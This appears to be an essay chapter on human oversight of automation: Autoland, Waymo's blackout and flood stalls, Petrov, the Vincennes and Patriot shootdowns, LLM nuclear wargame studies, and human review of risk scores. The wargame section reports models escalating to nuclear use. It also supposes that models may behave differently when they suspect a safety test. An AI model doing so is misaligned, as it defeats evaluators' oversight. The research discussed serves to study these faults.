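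*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a follow-up to Bainbridge's paper, criticises safety engineers for treating variation in human behaviour as a fault to eliminate. It argues that most of their own solutions, including procedures and automation, would fail without people's ability to adapt. The captain of flight 1549 showed this ability when he started the power unit before the checklist called for it. But the co-pilot who pulled up on flight 447 also departed from procedure, so adaptability is valuable only when the person understands enough of the situation.

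### A machine takes over from the pilots

On 20 December 2025, an automated system took over from pilots in an emergency, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a small twin-engine aircraft, was flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the cabin rapidly lost pressure and Garmin's Autoland system took control. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, and it landed the aircraft safely.

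ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports Garmin's statement that the landing was the system's first use in an emergency. It also quotes the US aviation regulator as saying that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment". Garmin and the operator both have an interest in a favourable account, but nobody disputes the landing.

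Autoland's designers built it to land an aircraft whose pilot can't, so this was a new instance of a known kind of situation. The aircraft was working and a runway was available. Autoland would probably not have saved flight 1549, which had no thrust, and it's unclear how such a system would have handled the false data on the two A330s. One success also doesn't show how often it would fail.

The pilots could have overridden the automation but chose not to. Lack of oxygen makes that choice unusually hard for pilots to judge, because it impairs thinking but often leaves people feeling well, so a pilot may feel able to fly when she isn't.

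## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

When an aircraft's computers can no longer fly it, the pilots on board take over, and each crew has only one aircraft to handle. A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, carries nobody who can take over, so its operator employs remote staff who each help many cars. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco left hundreds of robotaxis needing that help within the same few hours. They belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

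### Remote assistance

When the software in a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to a *remote assistance* team. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the helper advises the car on the safest action but doesn't steer it, and the car normally then drives on. There is therefore a human in the loop only when the software requests help.

A traffic light without power counts as a four-way stop, where every car stops and drivers take turns. Waymo programmed its cars to follow this rule, but in some cases a car also requested confirmation from a helper that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published three days after the blackout, Waymo says that it introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

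### The afternoon and evening

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at the peak. Most of the times below come from Waymo's later filing with the state regulator (Waymo, 2026).

- **Noon.** Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours.
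- **3 p.m.** The company starts to call some cars back because its own buildings are losing power.
- **5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers take longer. Some cars stand still at junctions while they wait.
- **5:46 p.m.** The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* recounts. He sends five such messages in three hours.
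- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service and tries to park its cars or bring them home. It reopens the next day, except where the power is still off.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Meanwhile, the city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for police and fire crews 31 times, and one of them waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor reached executives almost at once because he could contact them directly.

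SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### Conflicting counts

In January 2026, Waymo refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released a figure three weeks later. City supervisors questioned the company at a hearing on 2 March. The company and the city still disagree on several points.

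| | Waymo's account | City officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that stalled | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | More than 1,500 cars |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | 62 | At least 63 |
| Cars that police or fire crews moved | Two that it knows of | At least two in one account, "many" in another |
| Start of the trouble | About 5 p.m. | "Almost immediately" |

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also reports more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure must therefore be the number of stops, about two per car. The count includes stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help, although Waymo argues that its records don't always show whether a car needed help. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

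Waymo reports that more than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, cars would have made more than three quarters of the crossings without stopping for as long as two minutes. The four-way-stop rule therefore worked most of the time, and the cars caused the most trouble while waiting for permission to apply it.

Waymo's filing and the press reports of the hearing don't give the number of requests for confirmation. KQED reports that Waymo has about 70 helpers for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, says they work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Neither outlet makes clear whether all 70 work at the same time, so fewer may have been on duty that evening. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of helpers to cars.

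### How a queue gets out of hand

Here is an invented example. Suppose the helpers can clear 20 requests a minute, and requests arrive at a steady rate.

| Requests per minute | Waiting after an hour | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None |
| 25 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |

At 5 requests a minute, no queue forms, and the helpers are idle three quarters of the time. At 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait an hour for an answer. If demand then falls back to 5 a minute, the helpers still need 80 minutes to clear the backlog.

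A real fleet would not build up a queue this long, because a car waiting for an answer can't drive to the next junction and send a second request. With 829 cars, the queue could not have exceeded 829 requests, and it would have reached that number only if every car had stopped.

On ordinary days this team would look as if it had more than enough people. If cars run into trouble independently of one another, the number of requests per minute follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often unrelated events coincide. With an average of 5 requests a minute, more than 20 would arrive in about one minute in 12 million, or roughly once in 23 years. A manager could look at years of records and conclude that the team would never fall behind.

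The calculation assumes that cars need help independently of one another, and in a blackout they don't. One dark signal surprises only the few cars that pass it, but when a third of a city's signals go dark, the whole fleet faces the same surprise. A team of human helpers sized for scattered requests then can't keep up, much as a second opinion loses its value when both judges make the same mistakes. Waymo had too few helpers that evening, but they answer requests every day, unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who lose their skills because they rarely step in.

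Queueing theory gives a more general form of this result. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a study of remote help for self-driving vehicles, found that the size of the batches in which requests arrive affects performance more than the average arrival rate does. In the study, a batch comes from one vehicle whose difficulty creates several jobs at once, but the same arithmetic applies to a city. In the invented example, 300 requests cause no delay when spread evenly over an hour, but if they all arrive in one minute, the last car waits 15 minutes.

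The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith noted that images from that night showed some robotaxis blocking others. Helping the second car in a line does nothing until the first one moves, so a team that answers requests in order of arrival can waste much of its effort. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could delay cars even more than a shortage of helpers would. He also considered a failure of mobile networks, as did other experts in the first days. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

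### Was it unprecedented?

In its filing, Waymo calls the blackout a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

Each is right about a different part of the system. For a single car, a dark signal was a new instance of a known kind of situation, and the car's designers had provided a rule for it. The fleet and its helpers faced covariate shift, because the mix of cases had changed suddenly while the right answer at each junction stayed the same. The smaller outages had not tested how the helpers would cope with such a change, so the situation was unprecedented for Waymo. But anyone could have foreseen it by multiplying the number of cars by the likely number of requests per car. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving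 cars, made a similar diagnosis in Fortune (2025). He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure".

### Drivers and police at the same junctions

Human drivers had the same rule and didn't need anyone to confirm it. Hoodline (2025) describes videos of frustrated drivers steering around robotaxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Some drivers couldn't get past. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hailing driver, told state regulators that he had been stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo with no driver to talk to.

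Human drivers also struggled without help. Moran (2025), in *Waymo robotaxis halted during San Francisco power outage*, reports that police officers, fire crews and city officials helped keep traffic moving. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that the streets went into gridlock, and her department advised residents to stay at home. Waymo blames the congestion mainly on the number of dark signals, and in its filing it also mentions erratic driving by others. That explanation serves Waymo's interests, but the police probably would not have directed traffic if the four-way-stop rule had been enough for human drivers.

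Nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers blocked a junction, crashed or held up an ambulance that night, so any comparison with robotaxis is limited. Human drivers kept moving, if slowly, in conditions where some robotaxis stopped for long periods. They could do so because each driver decided alone.

Police officers can also handle a surge better than remote helpers, because an officer in the middle of a junction directs every car that arrives, while a remote helper answers one car at a time. The officers could see the whole junction, too.

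### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request help less often. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there ask for fewer confirmations before crossing dark signals. An alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond before a queue builds up. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives said the company had improved staffing for large incidents and set up a way to sort urgent problems from minor ones, but they would not say how many people it had hired.

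The company responded to the failure by removing the human check at dark signals. Whether that was wise depends on how often the helpers had prevented a mistake. If they almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, the check caused long delays and added little safety. If they regularly told cars to wait for a pedestrian or a fire engine that the software had misjudged, removing the check reduces delays but makes the cars more dangerous. Waymo's public accounts of the blackout don't include how often helpers prevented mistakes, although the company presumably has that figure.

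The remedy also doesn't change the hotline. From July 2026, a state law requires operators to connect emergency crews with a person within 30 seconds. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, contrasted that limit with the dispatcher's wait of almost an hour. He also asked how helpers in the Philippines could judge conditions on a dark street in San Francisco, and Waymo replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. That seems plausible, since a helper in San Francisco would have faced the same queue.

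### The demand for proof

Critics worry more about an earthquake than about another blackout. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". He and Cummings want operators to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants rules that guarantee backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure, and Koopman suggested mock disaster drills that city officials could attend.

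Like the blackout, an earthquake would cause problems for every car at once, but it could also block roads, cut mobile networks and injure people. A map of blacked-out areas wouldn't show a collapsed wall, and a larger team of helpers couldn't assist cars that were unable to contact it. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed helpers and a city that has come to depend on robotaxis.

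The transportation authority wants California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, to write detailed requirements for disaster response. SFTWA, a group of taxi workers, quotes that demand with approval in its filing. Unlike the authority, the group's members compete with Waymo for passengers. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules should address, since the company had already identified improvements.

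That reply is weakened by the fact that the next surprise is unlikely to resemble the last. Waymo's update for dark traffic signals, like Airbus's software fix, can't protect against a problem that nobody has found yet. A drill with an invented disaster would at least show how quickly the queue grows and whether anyone answers the hotline.

### The floods of 2026

Flooding was the next surprise for Waymo's whole fleet. Five days after the blackout, the company paused its San Francisco service for a few hours because of a flash-flood warning. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reports that the company suspended service in six southern cities in May 2026. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo was updating the software that detects flooded roads.

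On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. It still had cars on the road when the water rose. At about 10:20 a.m., one stopped on Oak Street in front of a spouting manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger whose car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. He could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling. Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m.

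If the passenger guessed right, simultaneous calls overwhelmed the staff who talk to riders. Those staff are a separate team from the helpers who answer the cars. A flooded street is a harder problem for a car than a dark signal, because there is no simple rule for judging whether the water is too deep. Marking the region as flooded might make the cars more careful, but it wouldn't show them which lane to use.

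Some human drivers misjudged the water too. At about 10:35 a.m. firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars at another flooded junction. Stopping in front of shallow water obstructs other traffic, but driving into deep water is far more likely to kill someone. We can't tell from a few reported incidents which mistake was more common.

When forecasters predicted more storms and unusually high tides for the following week, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its service across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The mayor, who had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, thanked the company. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, describes the pause as indefinite.

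This was a better use of human judgment than confirming crossings one at a time. Managers used the storm forecast to make one decision for the whole fleet before any car needed help. But an earthquake gives almost no warning, and people may need transport most just when the operator wants its cars off the road.

### The record on ordinary days

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have a strong record in everyday traffic. The company told the March hearing that in San Francisco they have 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do over the same distance. Waymo bases this comparison on estimates of human crash rates that it publishes on its own website, so the exact figure depends on its choices, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

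A person choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver on an ordinary day should give that record far more weight than the videos of blinking cars. Famous incidents like the blackout distort judgment because people see videos of them but not of the crashes that didn't happen.

The record doesn't tell us much about days like 20 December, though, because a car that stands at a junction for half an hour doesn't count as a crash, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it. Such problems have continued as the fleet has grown. In November 2026, California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were setting up a roadblock. Nobody was hurt, so the injury figures don't include these incidents.

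Human drivers cause more crashes than robotaxis, but they rarely all make the same mistake in the same hour. Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software and relies on the same few dozen helpers. The fleet can therefore perform much better than human drivers on average and still be worse for the city on its worst evening. An injury rate per mile measures only the average.

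## Attack warnings and simulated international crises

A missile-warning system may report nothing for years, so its value depends on the few minutes when it does. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that Oko reported the launch of five intercontinental ballistic missiles from the United States. The satellites looked for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, and sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he judged it a false alarm and waited for other sources to confirm an attack. None did.

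In interviews years later, Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for judging the warning a false alarm. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, was new and he didn't fully trust it, and the warning had passed its many internal checks suspiciously fast. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles as they came over the horizon, showed nothing in the following minutes. He also said he had never been sure the alarm was false.

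Petrov's superior, Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, also described the false alarm in memoirs published in the 1990s, so the main events don't depend on Petrov's word alone. But only Petrov could report what he was thinking, and he did so long after he knew he had been right. It is also unclear how much depended on him. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched nuclear weapons on evidence from a single system, though Russia had an interest in saying so.

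His argument about the five missiles is sound in any case, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on any night the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000 and the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000. An alarm is then 100 times as likely to be false as real. Suppose also that half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, while one real attack in 100 would begin that way. An alarm that shows five missiles is then 5,000 times as likely to be false as real.

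Nobody had ever seen a nuclear attack begin, so Petrov couldn't have learned from experience how many missiles to expect. His expectation came from the theory that an attacker would not send only a few, because the Soviet Union could then strike back. This is close to what Felin and Sako mean when they credit people with reasoning beyond the data, although a current language model could make the same argument if told the number of missiles.

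### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes acted against what their own system showed. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. According to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST's archive of American diplomatic history, the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. They shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

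The Vincennes carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft. In the first official account, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the plane had been outside its air corridor, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found it had been inside the corridor, at 10,000 feet and climbing. Crew members also remembered a military identification signal, but Snopes notes that every console had shown the type that civilian and military aircraft share.

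Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame fell on sailors who had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat. They were under attack and expected more, and they seem to have interpreted the readings to match that expectation. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

That verdict puts too little blame on the machine's designers. Operators had to read the plane's altitude as a number on a small screen and work out whether it was rising. As on Air France flight 447, the computers had the important information but presented it badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and said that nobody would face disciplinary action. The memo approving the findings of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the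 Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) also withdraws an administrative censure.

### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

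A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had little outside information because it was working without its full communications. The crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat and neglected false alarms.

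In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. That would suit a mass missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots also hit two friendly aircraft, a tiny share of the flights but nearly one in five of the 11 engagements. The board recommended giving operators more control.

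| Case | What the machine reported | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles (false) | Overrode it | No harm |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing (true) | Acted as if it were diving | 290 deaths |
| Patriot, 2003 | Missiles (false) | Accepted it | Three deaths |

Each of these cases is famous for its outcome, and a writer could use any one of them to argue for or against a human in the loop. All three had a human approver. Petrov did better partly because his system had a second, independent source of evidence and he had time to wait for it, while the Patriot crew had neither. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes and the correct figures on their screens, but they were fighting a battle at the same time.

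Faster analysis could help by giving people more time, which Chatham House sees as an advantage of using AI for early warning. In the same article, it warns that AI could also report attacks that aren't happening. The extra time is useful only if people spend it looking for independent evidence.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Petrov had to judge whether a warning was true. Leaders who believe a warning must then decide what to do, and researchers study such decisions in *wargames*, exercises in which players respond to an invented crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how human experts and language models played the same wargame. The models are now old, but few other studies include a large group of experts for comparison.

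The 214 experts had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. They advised the US President in a fictional 2026 crisis in which a US carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The President's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

In the first move, the teams decided when the ships could fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and whether China then tried to escalate.

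GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. In each one, the model wrote out a discussion among six team members and then stated their choices. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed some differences. The choices of the experts and all three models changed with China's behaviour but not with the weapon's accuracy.

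The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects and more cautious in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting. Lamparth and colleagues scored aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. When the models wrote a longer discussion before choosing, their scores rose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' score, and GPT-4o exceeded it.

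Changes to the prompt sometimes had the wrong effect or none. Adding the President's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change any model's choices. The simulated team members also hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to.

These results are evidence against using those models as stand-ins for experts. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the models' advice, because the models were told to imitate a human team, not to find the best response. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, later told Politico, as quoted by The Decoder, that "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to the American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. Her team's 2024 results were more mixed than this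 suggests.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

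In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Each model played 14 sides, counting games against itself, and the table shows how often it reached each step.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
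| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because Payne's game sometimes raised a nuclear action by a few steps to represent an accident. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the 95 percent figure to nuclear threats, but the paper gives the same figure for actual tactical nuclear use.

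GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but under the game's rules this was partly good play. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a player that conceded would usually lose ground. A large enough lead in territory won the game, regardless of lost forces.

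League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found evidence that such rules matter. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The states avoided war, and did so again after one of them received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that state to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both the players' aims and the lack of a fixed menu of moves, so they can't say which difference mattered.

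Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. If this explanation is right, models should escalate even without an assigned goal, but League and Dawson's models did not. Both explanations could be partly true. League and Dawson propose testing them by running one model hundreds of times in a single scenario, with and without an assigned goal and with and without a menu.

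The largest recent study found much less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in 76 written crises, varying which nuclear-armed state faced each one. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, but less than 2 percent of any model's answers recommended using them.

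The models included GPT-5.2, which had a much higher rate in Payne's games. In those games, models competed to win over many turns, while the other study asked for a single recommendation. Neither rate predicts how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, and neither study included models as new as GPT-6 Astra.

### Why no game can settle who is better

A forecast can be scored when the event happens, but advice about nuclear war can't be scored this way because no two countries have ever fought one with each other. Jensen and colleagues did not specify correct answers or collect human answers. Lamparth and colleagues designed their simulated crisis so that no action was best. Advice that is more aggressive than an expert's is therefore not necessarily worse.

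Human players are also an unreliable standard, because they know that nobody will die. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes a 1983 US wargame, Proud Prophet, that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. League and Dawson say that games push human players towards action in a way that real crises do not. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a military analyst found that AI simulations led to conclusions similar to those from his own tabletop exercises, including that nuclear use often stays limited. Both methods could be wrong for the same reason if games encourage limited nuclear strikes.

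Language models may also recognise that they are in a game. Payne based his two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, including a young, Harvard-educated president and an unpredictable premier who had risen from humble origins. A model that notices this might escalate freely because nothing is at stake, or hold back because it suspects a safety test. The results would overstate its tendency to escalate in the first case and understate it in the second.

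Matlin (2026), in *Position*, also warns that in games where a language model plays a country and decides what happens next, the model's assumptions shape both the decision and its consequences. He argues that such games should not inform military plans or crisis policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that their proper use for now is to look for faults in AI advisors.

### What games can still compare

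Researchers can look for faults in an advisor without knowing the right answer. They can check whether it gives the same advice when nothing relevant has changed, whether it considers a wide range of options, and whether the wording of a question sways it.

Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, about the rate expected from an advisor that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time. On 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

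Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the crisis questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Human experts might be inconsistent too, as examiners are when they mark the same work twice, but the study can't show by how much. Lamparth and colleagues did compare consistency between moves. Of the human teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move, 94 percent chose them again in the second, as did 65 percent of the teams that had first chosen de-escalatory actions. For GPT-4o the figures were 100 and 86 percent, so its early restraint was a weaker predictor of its next move.

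The options a model proposes depend heavily on the question format. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, a sensible compromise that the original yes-or-no choice had ruled out.

League and Dawson saw a more worrying limit in wargames about Napoleon, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models repeated history instead of responding to a changed world, which is the fault that critics expect from machines in unprecedented situations. League and Dawson suspect that more detailed information about that world would help, but they haven't yet tested this.

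It is not always a fault when a model's advice changes with the wording of a prompt. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of cases when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real policy, since states differ in when they threaten to use nuclear weapons. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, though the choice of language should not affect that advice.

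Users may be able to use this sensitivity to limit escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports early evidence that two simple interventions reduced a small model's escalation in a 14-day wargame. The researchers chose a model without safety training because they expected it to escalate often, so the interventions may help better models less.

An official can test the consistency of a model's advice in minutes by asking the same question twenty times in different words. A team of experts would remember its first answer, so the closest equivalent is to ask several teams that haven't spoken to one another.

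## Whether a human reviewer improves AI advice

Many organisations have a person check AI advice before anyone acts on it. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how well this works when the advice is wrong and the reviewer has not been warned.

The county runs a hotline for reports of child neglect and abuse, and call screeners decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing its screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which statistical models calculate from records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and health services. If the models predict a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the system marks an investigation as mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to refuse one.

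For a time, the live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of these records, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66 percent of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory, but 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They also noticed when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15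 percent of the others in that range.

The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records system, which still held the correct history. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped, although they couldn't test it with past data. Even without suspecting a fault, a screener who read the file and formed her own view would have worried about a high-risk family, whatever the score was.

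The conditions favored the reviewers. As with Meehl's broken leg, they had a fact that the machine lacked. The calls were also ordinary for the screeners, while the models received inputs unlike their training data. Even so, the screeners went along with more than half of the wrong mandatory marks. They also refused a third of all mandatory marks, including many correct ones. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because screeners also have to consider recent investigations and how many staff are available. The study therefore shows that people can catch a machine's errors, but not that their decisions were better overall than the correct scores would have been.

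### Judges who override the algorithm

Bail decisions allow a stricter test because the judge's legal aim is narrower. American judges must release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates or arrests for new crimes. In many places they see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city.

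A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she is better at telling who is risky, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they estimated the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if free. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers could use the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate the risk among those whom strict judges detained.

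Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the average rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. These figures are close to what Meehl wanted, which was a count of how often people are right when they say a case is an exception.

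The best judges had no more experience than the others. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the best judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, although that hearing gave them no information about the next defendant.

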